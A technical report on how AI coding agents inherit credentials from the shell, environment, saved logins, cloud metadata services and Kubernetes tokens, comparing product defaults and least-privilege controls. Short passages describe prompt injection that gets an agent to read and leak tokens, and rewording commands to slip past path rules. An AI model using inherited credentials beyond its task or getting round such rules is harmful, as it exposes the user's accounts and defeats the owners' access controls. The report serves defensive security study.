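# How AI agents inherit the credentials of their host process, and why no one usually authorises it

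## Agents, processes and credentials

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools for executing commands, reading files or calling online services on a person's behalf. Much of this work requires permission. For example, a code repository accepts changes only from known contributors, and a cloud provider starts servers only for its customers. People and programs prove they have permission with credentials, such as passwords, access tokens, private cryptographic keys and API keys (long strings that identify a customer to a service).

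An agent seldom receives its own credentials. Somebody starts it from a terminal, an editor or an automated job, and it can then usually use whatever keys and logins that host process can use. In this credential inheritance, the agent gets access through its host, and nobody grants it separately. The mechanism is much older than language models, since operating systems have long attached rights to user accounts and let every program under an account share them.

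### Who is asking, and what they may do

A process is a running program, together with the memory and records, including user IDs, that the operating system keeps for it. According to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, each process has a real user ID, which determines who owns it, and an effective user ID, which the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks when the process tries to use shared resources. Linux uses a separate ID for file access, which normally has the same value as the effective user ID. Unless someone arranges otherwise, a program that a developer starts therefore runs under the developer's user ID.

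Security researchers call the identity that holds rights a principal. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define it as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so as "the unit of accountability". Two programs running under one account are one principal, so the access rules treat them alike, and whatever either does counts as the account holder's action.

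There is a practical reason for granting permissions to accounts rather than to individual processes. Most systems control access by attaching to each resource a list of the principals that may use it. These lists are hard to keep current when the principals on them appear and vanish by the minute, as processes do. Miller, Yee and Shapiro wrote in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that they knew of no access-list system that treated individual processes as separate subjects. Android has since given each installed app its own user ID, but a program started in a desktop terminal still normally runs as the user who started it.

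Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with a door where a guard checks that something the visitor possesses matches something he knows. In their airline example, a reservation agent and a boarding agent can both log in correctly, but only the boarding agent may print the passenger list.

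A remote service typically uses an API key to look up both the customer and the rights that go with the key. The key does not identify the program that sent it, and a copy works as well as the original. The key is often stored in a file that the developer's account can read. In that case, the kernel's check on the file is in effect the only control over which local programs can use the remote service.

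### The three parts of an agent

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as AI models that act on computer systems for a user by repeatedly calling tools. The model cannot do this without a harness, the ordinary program around it. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agent products, most of them for programming, and write in *Harness Engineering* that "an agent is a model plus a harness." *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the layer that turns model outputs into constrained actions and keeps track of the task between calls. A harness can be very small. The one in Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the eleven products, has roughly 100 lines and a single tool for running shell commands. Tracing the credentials also requires distinguishing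 a third part, the processes that the harness starts to carry out commands.

The model takes in text (and, in some products, images) and produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The developer supplies a schema for each tool, giving its name and the inputs it expects. When the model's reply contains a structured request to use a tool, the harness runs the operation, appends the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no such request. The model receives the schema and the result, but never the code that ran. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) finds broadly this loop in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, three widely used agents.

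The harness needs a credential to reach a commercially hosted model. In a sample request from Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)*, an early version of its documentation, the calling program takes the API key from its own settings and puts it in a header, a field sent alongside the message. So the one credential that nearly every agent depends on is outside the text that the model processes.

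The tool processes use most of the other credentials. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that people install on their own machines and found that they run "with the full privileges of the user who launches them". Every stage of the program has the same rights, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any one stage.

Some products run commands in a sandbox, which uses operating-system features to limit the files and network connections a command can reach. Of the eleven products that Barbaste and colleagues studied, Codex and Gemini CLI have built-in sandboxes, Claude Code offers one that the user must switch on, and Aider, OpenCode, OpenClaw and Mistral Vibe have none. Even a good sandbox may leave credentials readable. On Linux, Codex gives commands a read-only view of the filesystem and can cut them off from the network. Under those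 rules, a command could still read a key file, though it could not itself send the key anywhere.

An agent inherits credentials only through tools that run on the host. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, where the developer's files and logins do not exist.

### Using a credential without seeing it

Suppose the model outputs a request to run "git push", the command that uploads a developer's changes to a shared repository. The harness starts the git program. Git, or a helper program that it calls, finds a stored token and sends it to the repository's server, which identifies the developer from the token and accepts the upload. Git prints a confirmation, which the harness adds to the conversation. The model has processed the command and the confirmation, neither of which contains the token, yet the agent has used the developer's right to change the repository.

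*Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's account of building its hosted agent service, describes deliberately letting an agent use a credential. The service puts a repository's token into git's configuration while preparing the agent's working environment, so pushing and pulling work "without the agent ever handling the token itself".

Keeping a secret out of the conversation protects it less than keeping it where the agent's processes can't read it. A process that can read a key file to use it can usually print it too, and the harness passes whatever the process prints back to the model. In an earlier design of the same service, Anthropic ran model-generated code in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the credentials. This left the service open to prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. An attacker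 only had to get the model to read its own environment, and could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions.

In the git example, a reviewer who searches the agent's transcript for secrets will find none, and will learn very little from that about which credentials the agent used.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

Git succeeded here because of the account it ran under and the credentials stored in it. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". A program names a resource and an operation, and the system decides from the program's identity whether to proceed. Their example is open(), the function a Unix program calls to access a file. The caller names the file but doesn't choose a credential, and the call either succeeds or fails.

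The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. A program that counts the words in a report ordinarily receives the file's name and opens the file itself. It must therefore run under an account that can read the report, and that account can probably also read the developer's private keys. Only the program's code determines which of these files it opens.

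The developer's shell could instead open the report and pass the open file to the word counter. On Unix, the word counter would then hold a file descriptor, a small number that refers to an entry in a table inside the kernel, which the word counter cannot forge. It can read the report through the descriptor without naming a file or having a general right to open files.

However, passing a descriptor to a process does not remove the access it already has. On an ordinary Unix system, the word counter still runs as the developer and can open the private keys by name. Capsicum, a facility in the FreeBSD operating system, addresses this with a mode in which a process can no longer look up files in the shared filesystem and must work with the descriptors it has received. Miller and colleagues consider descriptors just short of true capabilities, partly because access lists still govern the channels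 that processes use to pass them to one another.

API keys fit neither description neatly. A program has to present a key, so strictly speaking someone selects the authority. But command-line tools make that selection automatically, so an agent that runs them only has to name a repository and the request goes through, as with open(). The key is also plain data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so a program cannot pass one on just by writing it into a file. API keys have no such protection, so an agent with access to a key file can copy the key anywhere text can go, including into the model's conversation. Because the agent never has to choose which authority to use, it is also exposed to the confused deputy problem, in which a less privileged party induces a more privileged program to misuse its authority.

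### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles include least privilege, the rule that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens any investigation, because fewer programs could have misused a given right. Another of the principles, fail-safe defaults, starts from no access and adds permissions for stated reasons. With credential inheritance, by contrast, an agent has access from the start, and someone has to think of a reason to remove it. Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat their principles as absolute, but they took a violation as a sign of potential trouble that calls for careful review. An agent's inherited access often does not get even that review.

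Part of the difficulty is that user accounts are too coarse. Miller and colleagues argue that to run a program with only some of the user's authority, a system must be able to treat each running instance as a separate subject, and that access-list systems in practice do not do this.

The tasks people give agents are also hard to specify. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can request permissions to match. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a user who asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is done. For this task, the agent needs only permission to open that page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write in GitLab. Nobody could have drawn up either policy before the user typed the request, and by the second request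 the agent has already read text from the page that an outsider may have written.

This is a good argument against expecting an exact fit, and broader access does make an agent more useful, but the argument does not justify giving the agent access to everything. A developer can decide in advance that an agent working on a website does not need the payroll system's password.

### A terminal and a build job

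This report returns to two settings. In the first, a developer starts a coding agent from the shell, the program that reads typed commands. The shell is the host process. It runs under the developer's account, and the developer has usually spent months logging in to repositories, cloud providers and company databases. The agent may also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes as an open standard for connecting AI tools to sources of data. The MCP specification makes authorisation optional and recommends inheritance for connectors that communicate over standard input and output, the usual method for local ones. These connectors should take their credentials from the environment, a set of named values that a process normally copies from the one that started it. The developer is at least present, and can watch the agent or refuse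 a command when the harness asks for approval.

An agent in an automated build job may have nobody to ask for approval. A build system starts a job whenever someone proposes or merges a change to a project's code, and a program called a runner compiles the software, tests it and perhaps publishes it. The runner, which is the host process, commonly has a job token, a short-lived credential that the build system issues to each job. It may fetch other credentials from a secrets manager, a service that stores them and releases them to the principals its policy allows. A team can add an agent as one more step, for instance to review each proposed change. The job's credentials were chosen for steps whose commands someone had written in advance, but the agent chooses its commands while the job runs, after reading text that may come from a stranger.

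## What a new process receives from the one that starts it

When a developer types an agent's name in a terminal, the shell starts the harness as a new process. When the model later outputs a command to run, the harness starts another process to run it. Credentials can pass from parent to child in the same way at both steps.

### Starting a process

A Unix-like system traditionally starts a program with two calls to the kernel. The first, fork, makes a near-copy (the child) of the process that calls it (the parent). The child starts with the parent's memory contents, user ID, working directory and open files. The second call, exec, replaces the child's program and discards its old memory, but keeps its working directory and usually its user ID. Programs such as sudo are an exception, because a mark on the program file makes the kernel run the program as the file's owner.

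The child also keeps the parent's open file descriptors after exec, except those the parent has marked to close on exec. A harness could accidentally give a command access to a secret this way, but that is fairly unlikely today because Python, Go and Rust mark the files they open by default.

Environment variables are passed differently, because exec discards the memory that held the old ones. The caller has to give the kernel a list of names and values for the new program, which the kernel copies into the child. The kernel doesn't interpret the values, and it accepts an empty list. Passing a parent's variables to its child is a convention of shells and programming languages, not a kernel requirement. A shell passes on every variable marked for export, and the standard libraries of Python, Node.js, Go and Rust pass on the calling program's whole environment unless the programmer supplies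 another.

Software for launching agents follows the same convention. According to *Environment Variables and Originator*, a documentation page for an unofficial Python library that runs OpenAI's Codex, Codex gets the current process's environment if the programmer omits the relevant setting. If the programmer fills it in, Codex instead gets those values and a few that the library needs to add. The page also warns that an incomplete PATH can stop Codex from finding the programs it depends on.

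A new process uses environment variables to find other programs, set its language and locate the directory for temporary files. Without them it often fails in confusing ways, which is the practical reason for copying them all. But developers also keep keys and passwords in the environment, partly to keep them out of source code, and a library that copies the variables cannot distinguish a secret from a language setting.

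The child's copy of the environment is independent of the parent's. If a developer deletes a key from the shell after starting an agent, the agent still has it. Anthropic's *Environment variables* describes this for Claude Code, which reads the shell's variables at startup and picks up later changes only at the next launch. To end a running agent's access, the developer has to stop the agent or revoke the key at the service that issued it.

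### What comes within reach

The user ID gives the child access to data that the parent did not copy to it. When an agent runs a command as the developer, that command can open the files in the developer's home directory, including private keys and other programs' saved logins.

According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex keeps its own login either in the operating system's keychain or in a file called auth.json under the home directory. OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample settings file, listed auth.json as the default in September 2026. A command that Codex runs can read auth.json unless a sandbox rule prevents it.

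Other running programs may also act for the child. Some accept requests through a socket, a connection point that on Unix can appear as a file. A standard example is ssh-agent, which is unrelated to AI agents. It keeps a developer's unlocked private keys in memory and signs login requests for programs that connect to its socket. Those programs can then log in to servers as the developer, even though the private keys never leave ssh-agent.

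A variable called SSH_AUTH_SOCK normally tells programs where this socket is. Removing the variable hides the address from programs that look for it there, but any process with the developer's user ID can still use the socket if it finds it some other way. Limiting access to sockets takes a separate control, such as the one OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes in Codex's network proxy. The proxy allows a restricted set of sockets by default, and an option with a name beginning with "dangerously" lifts the restriction.

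On Linux, a process can usually also read the environment that another process of the same user started with, because the kernel shows it in the /proc directory. If a harness removes a key from a command's environment but runs the command under the same account without a sandbox, the command may still be able to read the key from the harness's own environment.

### One shell under different settings

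Suppose a developer's shell has three exported variables. PATH lists the directories where the shell looks for programs. AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY is the secret part of a key to Amazon's cloud. DATABASE_URL is the address of the company database and, as is common, includes a user name and password. The home directory also contains a file with an access token for publishing software packages, and none of the variables refers to that file.

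Codex's shell_environment_policy settings determine which environment variables its commands receive. The commands can start with the whole environment ("all"), a short list of variables ("core") or none ("none"). *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the short list as PATH, HOME, USER, SHELL, TERM and the language settings. Codex can then remove every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, regardless of case. The table shows what a command started by the agent can access.

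| | Full | Full, with name filter | Core | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATH | yes | yes | yes | no |
| AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY | yes | no | no | no |
| DATABASE_URL | yes | yes | no | no |
| Token file | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With full inheritance, the agent can use both the cloud account and the database by running ordinary command-line tools. The filter catches the cloud key, whose name contains two of the three words. It misses the database address because it checks only variable names, and the password is in the value. Vaughan (2026), in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, therefore recommends excluding DATABASE_URL by name, along with REDIS_URL and PGPASSWORD. PGPASSWORD is PostgreSQL's standard password variable, but its name also contains none of the three words.

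The filter also removes variables it should keep. It removes TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM, a performance setting in a popular text-processing library, because the name contains TOKEN. It also removes GITHUB_TOKEN, which a developer may well want the agent's commands to have, and a tool that needs it may fail without a clear message. Checking values instead of names would catch some database addresses, but it could miss a short password that looks like an ordinary word, or flag a long random string that is only a harmless identifier.

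The core setting avoids this guesswork by keeping only variables known to be useful. This is an example of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, since a variable that nobody considered is left out. It also excludes harmless settings, such as the location of a Java installation or the address of a company's web proxy. An empty environment lacks even PATH, so OpenAI's example of that setting sets PATH explicitly.

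The last row of the table is the same under every baseline, because the policy doesn't affect files. Core even passes on HOME, which many programs use to find their saved logins. Removing HOME would not reliably help, since the standard SSH program looks up the home directory in the system's list of accounts. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Filesystem Security*, treats the environment policy and rules against reading particular files as separate layers of protection. OpenAI's September sample includes example rules for a directory of secrets and for files ending in .env, where developers often store a project's variables.

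A variable can also come back after the policy has removed it. By default, Codex lets the model request a login shell for a command. A login shell runs the user's startup files, where many developers export their keys. If one of those files exports the cloud key, a command run in a login shell has the key again, even under the core setting. *Advanced Configuration* lists forbidding login shells as optional hardening.

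Codex can also save a snapshot of the shell environment to speed up repeated commands. Vaughan warns that this feature writes API keys to disk in plain text. The environment policy does not protect the copies on disk.

### How Codex's default changed

At first, Codex passed its whole environment to every command, including OPENAI_API_KEY, the key the harness needs to reach the model. OpenAI's *feat: introduce support for shell_environment_policy in config.toml* (2025) ended this. It says that a command might sometimes have a use for the key, but that passing it on "does not seem like a good default". The accompanying note describes a check in which a sandboxed command tries to print the variable. The command printed the key before the change and nothing afterwards.

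The new default was the core baseline with the name filter switched on. After applying the filter, Codex removes any other variables the user has listed, then adds any values the user has set explicitly. If the user has written a list of permitted names, Codex then drops every variable not on it. Because Codex adds the explicit values after the exclusions, a developer can remove almost every variable and then deliberately restore one key. That comes close to granting the agent a credential, although the grant covers every command in the session and is not tied to a particular task.

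The minimal default lasted until 7 August 2025, when Michael Bolin, who maintains Codex, changed it to the full environment. *feat: change shell_environment_policy to default to inherit="all"* (Bolin, 2025) cites a user's report, issue 1249 in the project's public list. Bolin wrote that using the minimal setting, core, as the default had been "too clever", and that users could always choose the environment themselves when starting Codex. Bolin also revised the documentation, replacing a statement that commands received only a minimal subset "to avoid leaking credentials" with one that they received the full environment.

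The complaint behind this is reasonable, because in a minimal environment a command that works in the developer's terminal can fail for no obvious reason when the agent runs it. But choosing the environment at launch does not do the job of the policy it was meant to replace, which was to separate the harness's environment from that of the commands it runs. Under full inheritance, the harness passes on whatever the developer supplies at launch. A developer who authenticates Codex with OPENAI_API_KEY therefore cannot, by this method alone, give the key to the harness and withhold it from commands.

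Bolin left the name filter on, so in the worked example the August defaults would still have withheld the cloud key and passed on the database address. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* listed the same defaults in May 2026, with a full baseline and the filter active.

By September 2026, OpenAI's Chinese sample gave a different default, under which Codex skips the name filter unless the user asks for it. This may reflect a change in the program or a correction to the documentation. Vaughan still described the filter as automatic in July, so a developer who relies on it would do well to check the installed version. The September sample also contains a line that turns the filter on, which protects users who copy it but not those who never write a settings file.

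On the September defaults, the policy withholds nothing. An exported OPENAI_API_KEY reaches every command again, as it did before the policy existed.

Codex restricts the variables it passes to local MCP connectors more than those it passes to commands the model requests. According to OpenAI's list of settings, a connector gets additional variables from the developer's environment only if the configuration names them. One could defend this difference because a connector's needs are known, whereas the model may request any command. But that unpredictability could also be a reason to give the commands fewer variables.

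OpenAI's hosted version of Codex gives secrets to the setup process but removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This is easier in the cloud, where OpenAI creates a fresh environment for the task and can separate installing the project's software from running the agent. On a laptop, Codex starts inside the developer's existing shell.

Someone other than the user may have chosen the environment policy. Once the user has marked a project as trusted, Codex also reads settings from files inside the repository, and the file closest to the working directory takes precedence. Codex ignores certain keys in these files, including those that would redirect credentials to another server. OpenAI's list of ignored keys does not include the environment policy, so a colleague's settings file could apparently let the agent's commands receive more environment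 variables.

### Other products' defaults

GitLab makes editor extensions and command-line tools that run agents on a developer's own machine. Its *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* states that these agents can access every environment variable in the shell session except CI_JOB_TOKEN, GITLAB_OAUTH_TOKEN and DUO_WORKFLOW_SERVICE_TOKEN, which are all credentials for GitLab's own services. In the worked example, the agent would get both the cloud key and the database address.

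This resembles the first reason for Codex's policy, which was to protect OpenAI's key. A company knows what its own tokens are called and that commands seldom need them, so it can remove them without breaking much. It doesn't know what name a customer has given a database password, or how often commands need it.

Limiting one of an agent's tools achieves little if another tool lacks the same limit, as GitLab's treatment of files shows. The agent's tools for reading and editing files work only inside the project's repository and skip files that git has been told to ignore. These usually include .env files, which developers don't want to publish. But the agent's shell commands can read all files, including ignored ones and those outside the repository. GitLab discloses this and warns that the agents run without container isolation. It recommends running them in a development container that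 holds only the credentials the agents need.

Claude Code likewise takes the shell's variables when it starts, and the processes it launches inherit from its environment. Its settings files can add variables or change their values, but cannot remove them. As a workaround, Anthropic suggests setting an unwanted variable to an empty value, which child processes then inherit. A developer who noticed DATABASE_URL in the environment could blank it this way. One settings file belongs to the project and applies to everyone working on it, so a team could do this once for everyone.

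Claude Code has rules that can block the agent's access to a particular path, such as a project's .env file. Anthropic warned in its October 2025 documentation that the rules for shell commands were weaker. They checked only the beginning of a command, so writing the command differently could get around them.

Claude Code requests approval for one inherited credential, ANTHROPIC_API_KEY. If the key is in the environment of a user who has logged in with a subscription, Claude Code prompts the user to approve it once before using it in place of the subscription. In non-interactive mode, which suits scripts and build jobs, it uses the key without prompting. The approval determines which account the harness uses to reach the model, and therefore who pays. It does not cover what the agent may do with the other keys in the same environment.

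A few tools don't pass on the whole environment by default. Bernstein, a program that launches and coordinates other companies' coding agents, builds each agent's environment from a list of permitted variable names. Claude Code gets ANTHROPIC_API_KEY, Codex gets OPENAI_API_KEY and two related settings, and an agent of an unrecognised type gets no API keys. Bernstein drops everything else before the agent starts, including DATABASE_URL and AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY, unless the user adds it.

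Bernstein shows that an agent can work without its user's whole environment, at least if someone has listed what each product needs. The list is short because it covers the harness's own login and some basic variables, not every tool the agent might run. A user whose project needs a database has to add the variable for it by name, and so must at least consider whether the agent should have access to the database. None of the other defaults requires this. If Bernstein ran the agent under the developer's account without further isolation, the agent could still read the token file in the home directory.

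### Whether an agent holds a credential it never reads

Suppose the developer in the example asks an agent to fix a spelling mistake on a web page. The agent edits one file and never uses the database. It is not obvious whether the agent had the database password while it worked.

Under full inheritance, the agent's harness and every command it started had a copy of DATABASE_URL in memory. The model did not, because nothing had put the address into its conversation. But whether the model read the variable is a poor test of whether the agent had it, as the earlier "git push" example shows.

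A more useful test is whether the model could request a tool call that the harness would carry out and that would lead a program to authenticate with the credential. If so, the agent can use the credential without any further grant. It can use the password in DATABASE_URL, for example, as soon as its commands can run a database client that can reach the server. The agent has inherited that password even though it spent the session correcting a spelling mistake.

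By the same test, having a copy of a credential is different from being able to use it. The token file passes because a command could open it at any time, even though no process has a copy of its contents. An expired key fails, however many copies exist. OPENAI_API_KEY is an intermediate case when the harness keeps the key and successfully withholds it from commands. The agent then uses the key at every step to reach the model, but the model cannot use it for anything else.

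Codex's default sandbox for local work lets commands write in the project directory but blocks network access. A command there may have the database password but be unable to connect to a database on another machine. It can still print the password, which then goes to the model's provider with the rest of the conversation.

A reviewer can read the code of a spell-checker, find that it never opens a database connection, and reasonably disregard a variable that holds the database password. No reviewer can do the same for an agent, because its commands do not exist until the session is under way. The variables and files within its reach are therefore the best available evidence of what it could do, even if it never uses them. Afterwards, the database's log can show whether anyone logged in with the password, but not whether the agent copied it somewhere else.

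## How software finds credentials it was not given

An agent's commands can often log in to a cloud provider even when their environment contains no keys, because the software they run searches for credentials. Cloud providers publish client libraries, which are ready-made code for sending requests to their services. If a program does not supply a credential, the library looks for one in a series of standard places. The providers' command-line tools do the same.

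### The search order

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, calls this search the credential provider chain. According to AWS, its libraries stop at the first valid credentials they find and try to renew them automatically when they expire. The order varies somewhat between libraries. The AWS command-line tool, which an agent with a shell can run directly, checks ten places, which AWS lists in this order:

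1. Options in the command itself, such as the name of a saved profile.
2. Environment variables.
3. A role that the user's settings tell the tool to assume. A role is an AWS identity with its own permissions, which approved people, programs or services can take on temporarily.
4. A role that the tool can assume by presenting a token from another identity provider.
5. A login through IAM Identity Center, the AWS single sign-on service for an organisation's staff.
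6. The file ~/.aws/credentials in the user's home directory.
7. An external program, named in the settings, that supplies credentials.
8. The file ~/.aws/config.
9. The role of the container, if the tool is running in one of Amazon's container services.
10. The role of the virtual machine.

Because of this search order, removing a key from the environment may not stop a command from authenticating. In the earlier example, Codex's name filter withheld AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY from the agent's commands. If the developer had also saved a key in the credentials file, the tool would find no key in the second place it looks and continue to the sixth, where it would find the saved one. The command would still work, but under a different identity, possibly one with more rights than the removed key.

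AWS's programming libraries run similar searches. The Java library starts with Java's own settings, according to AWS, and the Python library, Boto3, also checks its predecessor's configuration files. Both check the virtual machine's role last. Boto3's *Credentials* says programmers can use that role without configuring anything, because the library tries it whenever it finds no credentials in the earlier places.

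Google Cloud's shorter equivalent, *Application Default Credentials*, lists three places where software looks for credentials: a file whose location is in the variable GOOGLE_APPLICATION_CREDENTIALS, a file that a login command creates in the home directory, and the service account attached to the machine. Codex's name filter would let GOOGLE_APPLICATION_CREDENTIALS through.

Microsoft's credential chain for its Azure cloud, DefaultAzureCredential, tries nine sources by default. They include the saved logins of three command-line tools and the Visual Studio Code editor, according to Microsoft's *Credential chains in the Azure Identity library for Python*.

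The search order matters when a developer has logged in on a server that also has its own identity. The AWS and Google libraries check the developer's saved login before the server's identity, while Azure's does the reverse. An agent doing the same job on two such servers could therefore act as the developer in one cloud and as the server in another, even with the same instructions. Its output might not show which identity it used. Microsoft says that programmers must enable logging to see which sources the Azure library tried. In Microsoft's sample log, four sources fail before the library succeeds with a login saved by the Azure command-line tool.

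These searches let a program move from a laptop to a server without any change to its authentication code, and they give programmers less reason to write keys into that code. But Microsoft recommends replacing the default search with one specific credential once an application is running in Azure, partly because anyone who changes certain environment variables for the whole machine can change which identity every application there uses.

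That advice suits an application whose needs its developers know. An agent may write a new script for each task, and the shortest working script relies on the default search. A developer can restrict the search to one source by setting the environment variable AZURE_TOKEN_CREDENTIALS, and scripts started from that environment would normally follow the restriction. But a script can change its own environment, so the setting guards against accidents better than against deliberate misuse.

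### Saved logins

Several of these places contain credentials only because somebody once logged in. The command "aws configure" saves the key a user enters in the credentials file, which AWS notes is plain text. These keys may have no expiry date. AWS recommends short-term credentials instead, and its newer "aws login" command obtains them from the user's existing sign-in to the AWS website. According to Simplified Guide, a site of technical instructions, this command still leaves a session entry in the configuration file and temporary credentials in the home directory.

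Short-term credentials are less useful to a thief because a stolen copy soon stops working. They do much less to restrict an agent on the developer's own machine. The agent's commands use the same tool and saved session as the developer, and the tool can obtain new credentials for as long as the session lasts. If the developer logs in through a browser in the morning, an agent they start in the afternoon may be able to use that session.

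Google's command-line tool stores its own credentials separately from those it saves for client libraries, so a developer who deletes one set may still have the other. By default, access tokens made from a developer's saved library credentials have a cloud-wide scope. The developer's own permissions still limit what a token can do, but the token is not restricted to the services a particular program needs.

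Boto3 supports one arrangement that requires a person at the time of use. An AWS profile can specify a device that generates one-time codes. When a script first assumes the profile's role, Boto3 prompts for a code and waits until somebody enters it. It keeps the resulting credentials only in memory, so the next script prompts again. These prompts would interrupt an agent, which is probably why few people would choose this arrangement for routine work. Entering the code shows that the developer is present and willing to continue, but it does not limit what the script does with the role afterwards.

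### Credentials from the machine

The last place in the AWS search is the instance metadata service, which a virtual machine in Amazon's EC2 service (an "instance") can query at a fixed local address. The service returns information about the machine and, if the machine has a role, temporary credentials for that role. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains that AWS replaces these credentials automatically at least five minutes before they expire, and that its tools fetch them without any instruction from the user.

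Computers elsewhere on the internet cannot reach the instance metadata service. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, says that any process or container on the instance can reach it. PacketMischief's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (2023) quotes Amazon's warning that "potentially any software running on the instance" can view the metadata.

Amazon later added a version of the instance metadata service that requires a session token. This helps against server-side request forgery, in which an outsider induces a web server to fetch an address, because the outsider often cannot make the server send the request that obtains the token. A program on the instance can send that request easily, and current AWS tools do so automatically, so an agent on the machine has the same access as before.

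Unlike an environment variable, a role can change while an agent is running. An administrator can attach a role to a running instance, and a change to a role's permissions applies to every instance that uses it. An administrator can therefore cut off an agent's access without stopping the agent. But widening a role for another application also widens the agent's access, and the administrator may not know that the agent exists.

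The machine's owner can restrict access to the metadata service with firewall rules. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* suggests rules that allow only certain operating-system users, partly because they "require you to make a decision about what software needs access". This is close to an explicit authorisation decision, but the rules apply to accounts, not programs. They would block an agent running under its own account but not one sharing an account with a permitted application. A sandbox that blocks all network access, such as Codex's default for local work, also stops commands from reaching the metadata service.

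Google's metadata server works similarly. According to Google Cloud, it gives a program a token with every scope that the administrator set for the machine's service account, unless the program requests a narrower one. This option is useful to a careful programmer, but it lets the program that receives the token decide how broad the token should be.

Because the search accepts the first credentials that work, it can also find somebody else's. AWS's *IMDS impersonation* (2025) warns that when AWS tools run on computers outside EC2, a third party may be able to run a fake metadata service that supplies credentials for an unexpected account. An agent making a backup could then copy files into a stranger's storage while each command reported success.

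### One storage request from start to finish

AWS's *Use an IAM role to grant permissions to applications* describes an administrator who creates a role named Get-pics. The role's trust policy allows only EC2 instances to assume it, and its permission policy allows only reading from one bucket (a named store of files) that holds photographs. When a developer starts an instance with this role, AWS checks that the developer may start instances and may pass Get-pics to one. Without the second check, people could gain rights they lacked by starting an instance with a powerful role and logging in to it.

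In Amazon's example, an ordinary application then reads the photographs. Suppose somebody later adds an agent to the same instance, and a user asks it how many photographs there are. There is no key in the question, the agent's instructions or the environment. The model outputs a command to list the bucket, and the harness runs it.

The AWS tool finds nothing in the first nine places. At the tenth, it gets the role's temporary credentials from the metadata service and uses them to sign a request to the storage service. The storage service verifies the signature, looks up the role's permissions and returns the list.

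| Where the check happens | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| AWS, when the developer starts the instance | The developer may give Get-pics to an instance |
| AWS, before it issues credentials for the role | The role's trust policy admits EC2 |
| The instance's operating system | The agent's account may run the AWS tool |
| The metadata service | The request came from the instance and, in the newer version, carries a session token |
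| The storage service, on the signature | The sender has current credentials for Get-pics |
| The storage service, on the permissions | Get-pics may list this bucket |

None of these checks identifies the program behind the request. The original application, the agent and an intruder's script would all pass them.

The administrator's decision still limits the agent. If the model requested a command to delete a photograph, the storage service would refuse, because the Get-pics role only allows reading. On the developer's laptop, the same command would probably run under a saved login, and the deletion might succeed. A narrow role on a machine with one purpose is a good control, even though it applies to agents and other programs alike.

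The control weakens as more software shares the machine. An EC2 instance can have only one role at a time, and all its applications share that role. If a backup job on the photo server needs to write to storage, the role must allow writing, so the agent can write too. Amazon's container service can give each task a separate role, which AWS recommends as closer to least privilege. An agent would benefit only if the person adding it set it up as its own task.

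### Service-account tokens in Kubernetes

Kubernetes is widely used software for running containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. It runs containers in units called pods and gives each pod a service account, an identity for software. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains that if nobody chooses an account, the pod gets the default one for its namespace, a named division of the cluster. Kubernetes then puts a token for that account in a file at a standard path inside the pod, whether or not the software there needs it.

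Where the cluster uses role-based access control, the default account can discover which operations the cluster offers and do little else. Every pod receives an identity automatically, but somebody has to grant it useful rights. This is a sensible default. However, if an administrator grants rights to the default account to get one application working, every other pod in the namespace that uses the account receives them too, including any that run an agent.

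When a program presents its token, the cluster's API server checks the signature, the start and expiry times, the objects that the token refers to (such as the pod) and the audience (the service the token is for). These checks can distinguish between programs more finely than those in the EC2 example, because a current token names the pod as well as the service account. An agent in its own pod therefore has a different token from the application's, but an agent installed inside the application's container can read the application's token.

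According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, a team can stop Kubernetes from supplying the token by changing one setting on either the account or the pod. If the two conflict, the pod's setting takes precedence. But the team has to know that the token is there.

Removing the token may not be enough on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. Each machine in the cluster has its own role, with the privileges it needs to start up and connect pods to the network. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* advises preventing pods from reaching the machine's metadata service, which supplies credentials for that role. Otherwise, an agent without a Kubernetes token could still use the machine's role.

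### Secrets managers

Cloud roles do not help with a database that requires a password, or with another company's service that requires an API key. Many organisations store these passwords and keys in a secrets manager, which avoids scattering them across files and makes them easier to replace. The manager must still check whether to accept each request, and it often relies on the host's role or service account to do so.

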